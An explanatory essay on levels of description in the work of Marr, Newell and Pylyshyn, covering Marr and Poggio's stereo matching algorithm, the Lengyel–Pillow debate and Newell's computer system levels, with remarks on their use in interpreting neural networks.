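# Levels of description in Marr, Newell and Pylyshyn, and their use in neural network interpretability

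## What is a level of description, and why did computing need several?

A level of description is a vocabulary and a set of regularities that someone can use to explain a system's behaviour without mentioning the details below it. A programmer who works out why a payroll program overpaid an employee will talk about hours, pay rates and a faulty line of code. An engineer could describe the same events by tracing the voltages in the computer, without mentioning pay.

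Between 1976 and 1990 David Marr, Allen Newell and Zenon Pylyshyn each argued that a computing system needs descriptions at several levels, and that at least one of them must specify what the system computes, knows or represents. Marr worked on vision, Newell on artificial intelligence and Pylyshyn on the foundations of cognitive science, and all three meant their arguments to cover minds as well as machines. Researchers now use the same ideas to study what goes on inside trained neural networks.

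### One program on two machines

A program can add whole numbers written as rows of strokes, with 2 + 3 written on a tape as two strokes, a blank and three strokes. *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021) works through the procedure for a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. The machine moves right along the first number until it meets the blank, writes a stroke there, and continues to the first empty cell after the second number. Then it steps back and erases the last stroke, leaving five. Adding any two numbers m and n this way takes m + n + 3 steps, so this run takes eight. An algorithm is a well-defined sequence of steps like this one that leads from an input to an output.

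Two workshops could build the machine, one from transistors and the other from water pipes. Dawson's cognitive science textbook *Mind, Body, World* (2013) describes a hydraulic switch designed by the computer scientist Danny Hillis, in which a weak flow of water controls a valve on a high-pressure line. The switch does the same job as a transistor, so a whole computer could run on water. A stroke would be an electric charge in one machine and perhaps a full tank in the other. The machines would differ in size, speed and running cost, but they would go through the same eight steps in the same order and finish with the same five strokes.

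Which description is useful depends on what someone wants to know. The machine finished with five strokes because it adds, and two and three make five. But explaining why 20 + 30 takes 53 steps when 2 + 3 takes eight requires a description of the procedure, which moves along every stroke. Charles Babbage's difference engine, a calculator made of geared columns, also adds, but it holds numbers in base ten and, as Dawson describes, adds its odd-numbered columns to the even-numbered ones before doing the reverse. Its running time follows a different pattern. If the water machine stops with four strokes on the tape, the explanation may be a stuck valve, which appears in neither the arithmetic nor the procedure. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, made this point about computers generally: errors at a lower level spread upward and produce behaviour that the higher level cannot explain. Describing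 a machine as running a certain program is therefore an approximation that holds only while the hardware works correctly.

Dawson also asks about a machine's architecture, meaning the basic operations built into it. Two circuits can combine logical operations in the same arrangement and still differ in architecture. One might have a separate device for each of the sixteen logical functions of two inputs, while the other builds them all out of AND, OR and NOT. The term "architecture" comes from Frederick Brooks, who helped create IBM's early computers at a time when each new hardware technology changed what the basic operations could be. Someone who knows the architecture knows which programs will run and what results they will give, without needing to know the circuitry. This was the practical reason for having levels. Newell remarked on how little programmers need to know about logic circuits,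 or logic designers about electrical circuits.

### Content and representation

The strokes on the tape stand for numbers. A state's content is what it is about or means, such as that the door is open or that there are two of something. A representation is an internal state or structure that has content and that the system uses because of that content. Two scratches on the machine's casing look as much like the number two as the strokes do, but they are not a representation because the machine does nothing with them.

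Newell argued that a data structure represents something because all the procedures that process it transform it in ways that fit an interpretation. The strokes meet this condition because, if each row stands for the number of strokes in it, joining two rows and removing the spare stroke gives the right result for every pair of numbers.

However, more than one interpretation may fit. The philosopher Carl Craver gives the example of a subtraction procedure that can carry out division, because the logarithm of a quotient is the difference of two logarithms, log(a/b) = log a − log b. If the input numerals stand for logarithms and the user reads the result as a logarithm too, the machine has divided without any change to its internal workings. Craver concludes in *Levels* (2015) that a change of context can change the computation, so inspecting the mechanism alone will not always reveal what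 a machine is computing.

### Multiple realizability

In 1874 the telegraph industry depended on a single kind of relay, an electromagnetic switch that let a weak incoming current turn a stronger one on and off. Western Union owned the patent. The Automatic Telegraph Company, about to lose the right to use it, commissioned Thomas Edison to invent a relay without magnets. In Edison's relay, a wire dragged on a rotating chalk drum, and current flowing through the wire changed the friction enough to work the switch. Dawson, who tells the story, notes that the new device fitted exactly where the old one had been, although its physics was so different that the patent did not apply.

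Multiple realizability is the possibility that physically different systems share one higher-level description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam introduced the idea into the philosophy of mind in a series of papers in the 1960s. He was arguing against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical with one kind of physical state. If creatures with quite different nervous systems can be in pain, pain cannot be identical with any one of the physical states involved. This argument requires only that different realizers be possible. Philosophers closer to the brain sciences have looked for actual cases, which are harder to establish. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*, memory is probably multiply realizable and water is not. The same article describes an early objection: if all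 examples of memory are similar, they may share some physical property after all. The objection has less force against relays. The magnet and the chalk drum both use one current to switch another, but that similarity is just the relay's function, and Hillis's valve performs the same function without electric current.

The same freedom exists at a higher level, between what a system computes and how it computes it. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) used the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its component frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the fast Fourier transform, a serial algorithm, while one with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel optical method. The mathematics of the transform is the same in both cases and gives no reason to prefer either method.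 Marr concluded that the levels are "only loosely related", so a full account of one leaves much about the others open. He still considered hardware relevant, since the available mechanisms help determine which algorithm makes sense.

### Three senses of "level"

People use the word "level" for several relations, and arguments about levels often go wrong because each side means a different one. Craver suggests asking what is being ranked and what makes one item higher than another.

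Levels are often understood as parts and wholes. Transistors are parts of chips and chips are parts of computers, just as cells are parts of kidneys and kidneys are parts of animals. The items at each level are different things. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, call these levels of organization and argue that Marr's levels are not of this kind. An adding machine's algorithm, for example, is not a large component that contains the transistors.

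Another relation is abstraction, which means leaving out detail. Newell argued that the levels of a computer are more than this. Anyone can choose to describe any physical object, such as a chair, by its mass alone. But leaving out detail will not turn an arbitrary electronic circuit into a system of logic gates, because most circuits do not behave like logic gates under any description. Calling something a logic circuit is therefore a claim that could be false.

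Realization, the relation that matters most for what follows, holds between two descriptions of the same system when the facts in the lower description make the higher one true. The adding machine's hardware realizes the algorithm, and the machine adds by carrying out the algorithm. Craver classifies Marr's levels as levels of realization and warns against treating realization as a kind of causation. For example, the motion of the molecules in soup is the soup's heat, not its cause. An early Betty Crocker cookbook confused the two, apparently explaining that microwaves excite the molecules, which rub together and heat the soup by friction. Someone who asks how a program pushes electrons around a chip is making a similar mistake.

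The boundaries between kinds of level are not always clean in practice, and Craver's own essay refers in passing to Marr's "levels of abstraction" before classing them as levels of realization. Writers also disagree about whether levels belong to the world or to the people investigating it. In *Leveling the Field*, Kersten, West and Brook place Marr at one end, with levels as perspectives for inquiry, Newell at the other, and Pylyshyn in between. Newell wrote that computer system levels "really exist, as much as anything exists". If he is right, a researcher can be mistaken about which levels a system has, whereas if levels are only perspectives, the researcher can at worst choose an unhelpful one.

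### Marr, Newell and Pylyshyn

Marr worked at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and studied how a visual system gets from an image to a description of what is there. Neurophysiologists had learned a great deal about single neurons but, in Marr's view, very little about what the circuits were for. Marr and the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio first presented the framework of levels in a memo in May 1976, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, after long discussions that spring. Poggio later recalled that they started from a scheme he and Werner Reichardt had used for the fly's visual system, with levels for cells and circuits, for algorithms and for the behaviour of the organism, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. The memo listed four levels. Marr's book *Vision*, published in 1982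 after his death in November 1980, reduced them to three, the computation, the algorithm and its implementation.

Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, had been building problem-solving programs with Herbert Simon since the 1950s. He delivered *The Knowledge Level* at Stanford on 19 August 1980 as the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It was printed in 1981 and again in 1982, so citations differ in year. Newell had noticed that researchers used "representation" almost technically but "knowledge" quite loosely. He proposed a level above the program, at which an agent's actions follow from its knowledge and goals. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he extended his treatment of levels to human beings.

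Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist who spent much of his career at the University of Western Ontario, asked what it would take for the computational view of the mind to be literally true. He addressed this question mainly in an article, *Computation and cognition* (1980), and a 1984 book of the same name. In both, the top level is the semantic level, which explains behaviour by the content of a person's or a machine's representations. Newell thanked Pylyshyn in his address for comments on a draft, so the three projects were not isolated from one another.

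### Neural networks, where nobody wrote the program

A programmer who writes an adding program knows the algorithm before the machine runs it. A neural network acquires its behaviour differently. It consists of units, usually in layers, and each unit holds a number, its activation. Connections run from one unit to another, and each connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly the first unit affects the second. To get a unit's activation, the computer multiplies each incoming activation by its weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

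a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The function f might turn negative sums into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Before training, the weights are typically random. During training, a separate procedure compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes, repeating this many times over many examples. People choose the arrangement of units, the examples and the measure of error, but not the steps by which the finished network turns input into output.

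The developers of such a network can read every weight and calculate every activation. They can also predict its output for any input, but only by doing the network's own arithmetic. The weights do not give them a general statement of what the network computes or what its internal states stand for. For example, one network in Dawson's textbook classifies musical chords. Thirty-six weights connect its twelve input units to three hidden units, which lie between input and output. Only an analyst who knows some music will see that the weights into two of the hidden units group notes that are major thirds apart, and that the weights into the remaining unit group notes that are major seconds apart. A current language model has billions of weights, and its analysts have no comparable theory to guide their search.

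A complete table of a unit's inputs and outputs may not determine which logical function it computes. Suppose a unit with two inputs outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If 1 stands for "true", the unit computes AND. If 1 stands for "false", the same unit computes OR, because its output is false only when both inputs are false. The weights are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the function either.

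A description of a whole network as recognizing chords is a higher level of description, and it covers the first layer as much as the last. The later layers are "higher" only in the sense that they are parts of the network downstream of the earlier ones, as the visual cortex is downstream of the retina.

Marr's argument about brains applies to neural networks with little change. *David Marr's Concept of a Computational Theory*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, summarizes his argument that a complete record of every molecule and every cell's electrical activity would still not explain how the brain processes information. Such a record is only hypothetical for the brain, but the equivalent for a neural network can be stored in a file.

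The designer of the adding machine can say what its strokes stand for. Nobody assigned a meaning to the hidden units of the chord network, so an analyst who says that one of them represents major thirds needs some other justification. The usefulness of the description is a weak one, since it can also be useful to say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. Pylyshyn held that computers and people are both "correctly described" as following rules that act on symbolic representations. This claim raises a problem he shared with Marr and Newell, which is how to tell when it is correct, and not just convenient, to describe a machine by what its states are about.

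## What did Marr's three levels require of an explanation?

Marr thought a complete explanation of a system had to cover what the system computes, why that is the right thing for it to compute, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. Saying that a machine adds, or that an eye and brain see depth, covers only the first of these.

### From four levels to three

The 1976 memo named four levels and called them "nearly independent". In a working paper that August, Marr placed transistors, diodes, neurons and synapses at the bottom level and mechanisms, such as adders, multipliers and memories, at the second. Algorithms were at the third level, and the theory of the computation was at the top. Marr called the distinction between algorithms and mechanisms "rather subtle", because the form of an algorithm can severely restrict which mechanisms can run it, and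 vice versa. *Vision* (Marr, 1982) replaced the two lower levels with a single level of physical implementation.

Of the three remaining levels, the computational level covers the goal of the computation, why that goal is appropriate, and the logic of the strategy. The algorithmic level covers how the input and output are represented and the procedure that turns the input into the output. The implementational level covers how the representation and procedure are physically realized.

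A complete understanding needs all three levels, but a particular fact may need only one or two. The eye's physical mechanism mainly explains the afterimage that follows a glance at a light bulb. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. The brain presumably contains a network with two stable states, but Marr thought few people would accept an explanation of the flipping that left out the two solid shapes the drawing could depict.

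### The cash register

Marr's introductory example was a supermarket cash register. It computes addition, which maps a pair of numbers to a single number. The order and grouping of the numbers make no difference, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has a negative that cancels it. These properties hold in any system of numerals.

Marr explained why the register should add prices and not multiply them by appealing to what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should have spent nothing. These expectations correspond to the properties of addition, and Marr wrote that it was a theorem that these properties define addition.

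Strictly, Marr's four conditions don't determine addition. A register that cubed two prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would satisfy all four, and would charge about £1.26 for two items at £1 each. Requiring the total to rise by a penny when the price of an item rises by a penny would exclude this register. Adding that condition is easy and leaves Marr's method intact, but the example shows that a list of reasonable constraints may fail to determine a function even when it appears to.

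The register also needs numerals and a procedure for adding them. With Arabic numerals, it can add the rightmost digits first and carry. The choice of numerals affects which operations are easy. For example, powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic notation, and powers of two in binary. A child with a pencil may use the same procedure that the register's transistors implement.

Bechtel and Shagrir argue that the distinctive part of Marr's computational level is the reason a system computes what it does, because investigators must look at the system's surroundings to find it. Many commentators have ignored this part and treated the level as a statement of what the system computes. Bechtel and Shagrir's example is a brainstem network that receives signals for the eye's velocity and produces signals for its position. The network computes an integral, a running total of velocity over time.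 It computes this function because the eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity.

An explanation must do more than name a goal. Marr (1977) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence* that "take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess but hardly describes the computational problem of achieving it.

### The matching problem in stereo vision

Marr and Poggio's work on stereo vision was the fullest early test of the scheme. A person's two eyes view a scene from slightly different positions, so an object's image falls in a slightly different place in each. This difference, called disparity, depends on how far away the object is. To measure it, a visual system has to pick a spot on a surface in one image, find the same spot in the other (the difficult step), and compare the two positions.

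The psychologist Bela Julesz had shown how difficult it is to match the two eyes' images by making random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns that look random to either eye alone. When each eye views one pattern, shapes appear at different depths, so the brain must be able to match the dots without first recognizing any object. With just four dots in each image there are 16 possible pairings, of which four are correct and 12 are "false targets". One wrong solution gives every dot exactly one partner by pairing the dots in reverse order. A viewer who adopted it would see four squares receding in a line, but nobody sees this.

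The images alone do not rule this solution out. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, found the missing information in two facts about physical surfaces:

- A point on a surface has only one position at a time. This justifies the uniqueness rule, that each item in an image has at most one disparity.
- Matter holds together in objects, whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. This justifies the continuity rule, that disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. The exceptions are the edges of objects, which take up little of an image.

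The rules apply only to items that mark a definite place on a surface, such as a scratch or the edge of a shadow. They do not apply to raw brightness, because one point in an image can receive light from two surfaces at different distances, such as a goldfish and the glass of its bowl.

Marr used the density of the dots to argue that the two rules are enough to pick out the correct matches. If a fraction v of the positions in each image hold a black dot, and black dots can match only black dots, then the density of matches at the true disparity is v, because every dot has its real partner. At a false disparity the density is v², because a match occurs only when two unrelated dots happen to line up. For a pattern half filled with dots the densities are 50% and 25%, and for one that is 5% filled they are 5% and 0.25%. If a surface keeps roughly the same disparity over a large enough area, the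 true matches there will clearly outnumber the false ones, and the uniqueness rule then excludes the false ones. Marr acknowledged that this version skips some subtleties, but it gives a reason to expect the right answer from any procedure that obeys the rules, which a successful run of one program could not do.

### The update rule

Marr and Poggio's algorithm uses a network with a cell for every possible match, identified by its position (x, y) and its disparity d. A cell has the value 1 if the network currently accepts the match and 0 if it does not. At the start, every cell where two dots could match has the value 1, false targets included. Then all the cells are updated together, again and again, by the rule

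Cₜ₊₁(x, y, d) = σ[E − εI + C₀(x, y, d)]

Here E is the number of active nearby cells with the same disparity. I is the number of active cells along the two lines of sight, which are rival matches for the same left dot or the same right dot. The constant ε sets how strongly rivals inhibit the cell, and C₀ is the cell's starting value. The function σ gives 1 if the sum in the brackets reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The excitatory term E applies the continuity rule, and the inhibitory term −εI applies the uniqueness rule.

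The four-dot puzzle is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the dots are evenly spaced, ε is ½, the threshold is 1, and all cells with the same disparity count as neighbours. These values suit the small example and are not the published ones. All 16 cells start at 1. Each has six active rivals, three for its left dot and three for its right, so inhibition subtracts 3 from every sum.

| Possible matches | Number of cells | Active neighbours, E | E − 3 + 1 | New value |
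|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots in the same place in both rows | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dots one place apart | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dots two places apart | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dots three places apart | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

After one step only the four correct matches remain. On the next step each has three active neighbours and no active rivals, so its sum is 4 and it stays on. Each false match now has two active rivals and no active neighbours, so its sum is 0 and it stays off. The reverse-order solution fails because its four matches all have different disparities, so none supports another.

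A real stereogram takes longer to solve. In their two-dimensional version, Marr and Poggio set ε at 2 and the threshold at 3, with a neighbourhood five cells across and seven layers of cells, one for each disparity. Given a half-filled pattern that concealed a stepped shape like an upside-down wedding cake, the network reached a stable, ordered state after 14 rounds. It can also fill gaps in a sparse pattern to find a continuous surface, much as people do. With these settings, a cell that starts at 0 but has six active neighbours and one active rival gets 6 − 2 + 0 = 4 and switches on.

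The rule does not refer to neurons, and Marr and Poggio tested it as a computer program. They expected that if a brain used it, physiologists would find many groups of neurons arranged in layers or columns, with each group sharply tuned to one disparity. Neurons within a layer would excite one another, and neurons in different layers would inhibit one another along the lines of sight.

The levels separate these statements by the kind of evidence that could count against them.

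| Statement | Level | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Matches are unique and disparity is mostly smooth. | Computational: what | A false set of matches that also obeys the rules |
| The rules suit the task because surface points have one position and matter is cohesive. | Computational: why | Ordinary scenes in which surfaces behave differently |
| Cells count support from neighbours and subtract for rivals. | Algorithmic | Human successes or failures that the procedure would not produce |
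| Layers of sharply tuned neurons excite and inhibit one another. | Implementational | Recordings that show a different arrangement |

### How loose is the coupling?

By the time he wrote *Vision*, Marr had rejected this algorithm as an account of human sight. The network can solve a stereogram without eye movements, whereas people whose eyes are held still relative to the images see very little depth. Some people can fuse a pair of images when one is 15% larger than the other, which is hard to explain with such a network. Recordings suggested that there are roughly three classes of disparity-tuned neuron, for near, far and almost zero disparities, but the algorithm needed many.

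Marr and Poggio published a replacement algorithm in 1979. It matches coarse features first and uses the rough result to guide the matching of finer ones, while eye movements bring the remaining disparities within range. Marr emphasized that the computational theory was the same for both algorithms. The constraints of uniqueness and continuity stayed the same even though the procedure and the neurons expected to implement it changed, which is good evidence for his claim that the levels are "coupled, but only loosely".

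In an earlier theory of Marr's, the proposed algorithm could be right even if the proposed implementation was wrong. He had suggested that neurons in the retina carry out an algorithm for separating the lightness of a surface from the light falling on it. According to *David Marr* (1991), an appraisal of his papers, later recordings pointed to the visual cortex instead, but newer neural network algorithms for the same task resembled the one he had described.

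The stereo work gives more mixed support to Marr's other claim, that research should start at the top level. In its favour, he could identify a specific mistake in several rival networks. Their cells inhibited matches lying in the same direction from the viewer, when they should have inhibited matches along each eye's line of sight. This assumes that only one surface is visible in any direction, which is false when someone looks into a shallow lake and sees both the water's surface and the bottom. Adjusting the strength of the connections would not have fixed the mistake, because the networks were computing the wrong thing.

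However, the computational theory specified only what any candidate algorithm had to compute. Marr and Poggio needed experiments on perception to learn which correct algorithm people use, and these lower-level data both suggested the first candidate and eliminated it. Julesz and Derek Fender had found that once a viewer fused two images, they could be pulled about two degrees apart before the fusion broke. Networks like Marr and Poggio's show the same kind of persistence, so several researchers looked for one, though Marr later judged that they had not done so "very sensibly". Matching itself worked only for disparities below about a third of a degree, so the persistence probably came from a memory that stored the result.

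### Type 1 and Type 2 theories

Starting at the top also assumes that a computational theory exists. In his 1977 paper, Marr doubted that one always does. He said a problem has a Type 1 theory if its solution divides into an account of what is computed and why, and a separate choice of algorithm. Stereo matching and the Fourier transform were examples. A Type 2 theory applies when many processes act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description".

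Protein folding was his main candidate. Many forces act on a protein's long chain as it moves about in fluid. Only a few are decisive at any moment, and different ones are decisive at different times. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, and will probably go wrong at whatever stage they become decisive. The most promising research at the time simulated the forces in detail until the chain settled. Marr did not consider the dichotomy strict, and allowed for cases in between.

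Marr put some of his own work in the Type 2 category. Julesz had a neat theory of when people can tell two visual textures apart, based on simple statistics of brightness at points and pairs of points. Marr's alternative was an untidy collection of processes that group lines and blobs, with apparently arbitrary preferences for vertical and horizontal arrangements, and he admitted that it was less attractive. But Julesz himself had found textures that differed in these statistics and still looked the same to people, and Marr suspected that the neat theory only approximated what the untidy processes did.

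Marr was less sure about language. The same paper cites Noam Chomsky's theory of English syntax as exactly what he meant by a computational theory, but a few pages later it suggests that an abstract theory of syntax may be an illusion. *Vision* keeps the first view and calls Chomsky's grammar "a true computational theory".

Researchers can show that a problem has a Type 1 theory by finding one, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Marr worried that a large program could hide the key to a simple theory among the many minor decisions that programming requires. He therefore judged Type 2 work severely. A program without a theory had only its performance to recommend it, so it had to perform well.

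Marr advised researchers to concentrate on problems that probably had Type 1 solutions. This was a sensible way to make progress, but it makes the top-down method's successes weaker evidence for using it everywhere. Stereo matching was a favourable case because Julesz's stereograms had already isolated the problem from the rest of vision.

### The Lengyel–Pillow debate

In 2024 *The Journal of Physiology* published two opposing articles that grew out of a debate at the University of Cambridge. The neuroscientist Máté Lengyel defended the three levels as a useful framework for neuroscience. Pillow (2024), who had taught the levels enthusiastically for years, disagreed in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*. Despite the title, he thinks the levels have some value, and he urges anyone new to them to read Lengyel's article with an open mind.

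Pillow's main complaint is that Marr favoured the computational level. Marr had written that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. Pillow accepts that starting with the computation has worked for relatively simple problems. In 1948, for example, Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain locates a sound by using delay lines to compare its arrival times at the two ears, long before there was experimental evidence for such circuits. But Pillow thinks the approach failed for object recognition. Marr's proposed stages of visual processing, including his account of edges, turned out to be dead ends for computer vision, and systems that learn from large collections of images overtook them. Pillow adds that neuroscientists discovered grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around,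 although no computational theory had led them to expect such cells.

This is a strong argument against always starting at the computational level. Bechtel and Shagrir, who defend the three levels as distinct, concede that Marr was too optimistic in thinking the relevant facts about the environment would always be apparent. It is a weaker argument against the computational level itself, because a researcher who discovers grid cells by recording from them still has to ask what they compute and how that helps the animal. Marr's 1977 paper had also allowed for problems like Pillow's hard ones, where nobody can usefully state the function, although it offered little advice beyond working on something else first.

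Pillow also disputes that the levels are independent. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski had raised this objection decades earlier. They accepted that one algorithm can run on different hardware, but denied that anyone could therefore expect to discover the brain's algorithms without studying the brain. Pillow similarly contrasts brains with computers. A computer science course can introduce the problem of sorting a list, then compare several sorting algorithms, without discussing hardware. In a brain, the pattern of connections may itself do the computing, so that describing the algorithm and describing the wiring are hardly separate tasks.

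Marr did let hardware influence the choice of algorithm. He thought highly parallel algorithms suit brains better than conventional computers, because brains grow nerve fibres easily, whereas wires are hard to lay in a computer. Bechtel and Shagrir offer a better defence of the middle level, using an example from cell biology. Two components that inhibit each other can form a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input falls well below that level. Biologists often find this arrangement in gene networks, and computer models show that it works across a broad range of settings. It explains the switching whatever the components are made of, so a description of organization can be distinct from a description of parts even in a living thing. But someone still had to study the parts to find the organization, so the example does not answer Churchland and Sejnowski's objection,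 which concerns discovery.

Finally, Pillow argues that the three levels are an arbitrary way to classify research. Poggio later added learning, evolution and other levels, for a total of seven. Recurrent neural networks have connections that form loops, so earlier activity affects later activity. Pillow finds these networks especially hard to classify and thinks they could plausibly belong to any of Marr's levels. But the levels classify descriptions and questions, so a network does not have to belong to just one.

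## How did Newell divide computers and human cognition into levels?

Newell's levels began as a guide to how engineers design computers. He thought they classified systems themselves, rather than questions about a system, as Marr's levels do. Only some physical objects are circuits, only some circuits are logic circuits, and only some logic circuits can run a program.

The scheme comes from a 1971 textbook that Newell wrote with Gordon Bell, who designed computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. *Seven Views of Computer Systems* (Bell, 1978) quotes the textbook's account of levels at length. An engineer defines a level by listing its components, the ways of joining them, and the laws for deriving the behaviour of the whole from that of its parts. Newell's later version adds a medium, which is whatever the components process.

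Each level has its own language. Bell and Newell count a long program as a single level if the programmer writes all of it in the same machine language, even if it contains subroutines that call other subroutines.

### One addition at every level

| Level | Medium | Components | How they combine | Laws of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Electrons, magnetic domains | Semiconductor and magnetic materials | Physical arrangement | Electromagnetism, quantum mechanics |
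| Circuit | Voltage, current | Resistors, capacitors, inductors, transistors, voltage sources | Wires between terminals | Algebraic and differential equations |
| Logic circuit | Single bits | Gates such as AND, OR and NOT, and memory elements | Wires between terminals | Boolean algebra |
| Register-transfer | Rows of bits | Registers, functional units such as adders | Transfer paths | Logical operations |
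| Symbol (program) | Symbols, expressions | Memories, operations | Designation, association | Sequential interpretation |
| Configuration | Amounts of data | Processors, memories, disks, switches | Communication links | Capacities and flow rates only |

Newell filled in all the columns for only the register-transfer and symbol levels. The circuit, logic and configuration rows follow the textbook, and the device row is a reconstruction. Newell treated logic circuits and register transfers as two sublevels of one logic level.

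Suppose a small computer reaches the instruction ADD 12, which adds the number in memory cell 12 to the number in the accumulator, a register that holds running totals. The accumulator contains 5 and the cell contains 3.

At the symbol level, the instruction is an expression with two parts. ADD refers to an operation and 12 refers to a memory cell. The computer carries out the operation, which leaves 8 in the accumulator, and moves on to the next instruction.

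At the register-transfer level, the same event is a short series of transfers, which *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) describes for a simple machine. One register contains the address of the next instruction. The processor copies the instruction from that address into another register and decodes it. The left part of the instruction selects addition. The processor sends the right part to memory as an address and receives the contents of cell 12. The adder then adds 0101 (five) and 0011 (three), and the accumulator receives 1000 (eight). An engineer would write this last transfer as A ← A + M, where M is the word from memory.

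The logic level has no adder, only gates. In each column of the sum, some gates take the two bits a and b, plus the carry c from the column to the right, and produce a sum bit s and a new carry c′:

s = a ⊕ b ⊕ c

c′ = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a ⊕ b))

The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". In the rightmost column, 1 and 1 give 0 with a carry of 1. In each of the next two columns, the carry is added to a single 1, which again gives 0 with a carry of 1. The last column contains only the carry, so its sum bit is 1.

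At the circuit level, a gate outputs a continuously varying voltage instead of bits, and the equations of circuit theory describe how that voltage changes over time. At the device level, electrons move through the layers of a transistor.

At the configuration level, the addition appears only as two words, the instruction and the number, moving from memory to the processor and using a little of the link's capacity. Bell and Newell called this the "chemical engineering view" of a computer because it resembles a plan of the tanks and pipes in an oil distillery. Newell conceded that the configuration level has no full set of behavioural laws. He drew it to one side of the hierarchy, above both the register-transfer and symbol levels, and considered it closer to an abstraction than to a true level.

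### Four common features

Newell said that all levels share four features, although the configuration level is a doubtful case:

- A specification at one level, with the starting state and the inputs, completely determines what the system will do. Someone who knows what the registers and memory contain can predict the 8 without knowing a single voltage.
- The behaviour of the whole results from local effects. The gates in the adder's third column respond to three bits and to nothing else in the machine.
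- Variety comes from structure. A designer with a large supply of one kind of gate can build an adder, a clock or an entire processor by wiring the gates differently.
- The medium is passive. The bits in a register stay as they are until a component changes them.

The knowledge level, which Newell went on to propose in the same address, breaks at least two of these rules.

Each level also has two definitions. The programmer's manual defines the ADD instruction by its effect on the accumulator, and the hardware design defines it as a series of register transfers. Newell considered neither definition more fundamental, but they have to agree. He used the term "architecture" for the register-transfer system that makes them agree.

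Bell came to disagree with Newell about the symbol level. He removed it from the hierarchy in his 1978 draft because programs concern function, while the other levels describe structure. The symbol level was also hard to place because some computers use a small built-in program to carry out each machine instruction, so there is one program within the register-transfer level and another above it.

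This objection counts against the idea that any competent engineer would find the same levels, since the two people who devised the scheme ended up drawing it differently. It does not show that programs lack laws of their own, and an engineer concerned with hardware may have little use for those laws. The number of levels also varied, from "at least four levels of system description, possibly five" in the 1971 text to at least five in a draft by Bell, Mudge and McNamara (1978).

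### Why levels might be real

A little algebra shows how a circuit can fail to have a logic level, which is the basis of Newell's argument that levels are real. Let v be a circuit's input voltage and F(v) its output voltage. To describe the circuit as a logic gate, an engineer needs a rule φ that sorts voltages into 0s and 1s, and a Boolean function G, such that

φ(F(v)) = G(φ(v))

for every voltage in the circuit's working range. In other words, the output bit must depend only on the input bit, and not on the exact voltage.

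A circuit that halves its input, which can range from 0 to 5 volts, doesn't satisfy the equation if voltages above 2 count as 1 and the rest count as 0. Inputs of 3 and 5 volts both count as 1, but their outputs, 1.5 and 2.5 volts, count as 0 and 1, and no function G can give two different answers for the same bit. Raising the cutoff to 3 volts makes the equation true, but only because every output is then 0, and nobody can build an adder from parts that always output 0. An inverter outputs almost 5 volts for any input below 1 volt and almost 0 for any input above 4. It satisfies the equation with G as NOT, as long as its input stays out of the range between 1 and 4 volts.

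Only some circuits therefore have a logic-level description, which is why Newell called levels "genuine specializations". We can't know whether a level has any physical examples until someone finds or builds one. This is a good argument that a level description can be false of a machine, but it does not show that only one such description is true of it, as the unit that computes either AND or OR illustrates.

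Newell added that computer levels have technologies, which he defined as routine ways of turning a specification at some level into a physical system that meets it, within limits of time and cost. He thought that nature partly determines which technologies are possible. Anyone can define a new level halfway between gates and programs, but engineers would still need parts for it that they can reliably make and combine.

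The history of the configuration level is harder to reconcile with this view. Bell and Newell proposed the level tentatively in 1971, when it had no accepted name. By 1978, according to Bell, engineers recognized it as a formal level. They may have discovered an existing level, or created one by developing a notation and a set of standard parts. Newell's argument about circuits doesn't show which happened, because it concerns whether a given machine fits a description, not where the description came from.

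### Why every level is an approximation

The adder shows how a fault at a lower level can produce a wrong result at a higher one. Each column needs the carry from the column to its right, and the gates take time to respond. If the accumulator copied the result before any carries had arrived, it would receive 0101 ⊕ 0011, which is 0110, and the computer would have added 5 and 3 to get 6. Neither the program nor the Boolean algebra, which ignores delays, would contain an error. Bell and Newell noted that engineers nonetheless usually treat the analysis of delays as part of logic-level work.

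Engineers keep such faults rare by following design rules, such as limits on how many gates one gate can drive or how deeply a program can nest its unfinished tasks. Newell observed that these rules turn design from a routine into a problem to solve. If a system becomes too complex for the rules to handle, building it requires invention rather than technology.

Another limit of computer levels, which matters for questions about content, is that they describe the machine but not its surroundings. In Newell's example of a computer aboard an airplane, the register-transfer level completely describes the computer's registers and transfers but does not describe the airplane. If the number in cell 12 were an altitude, the description would not include that fact.

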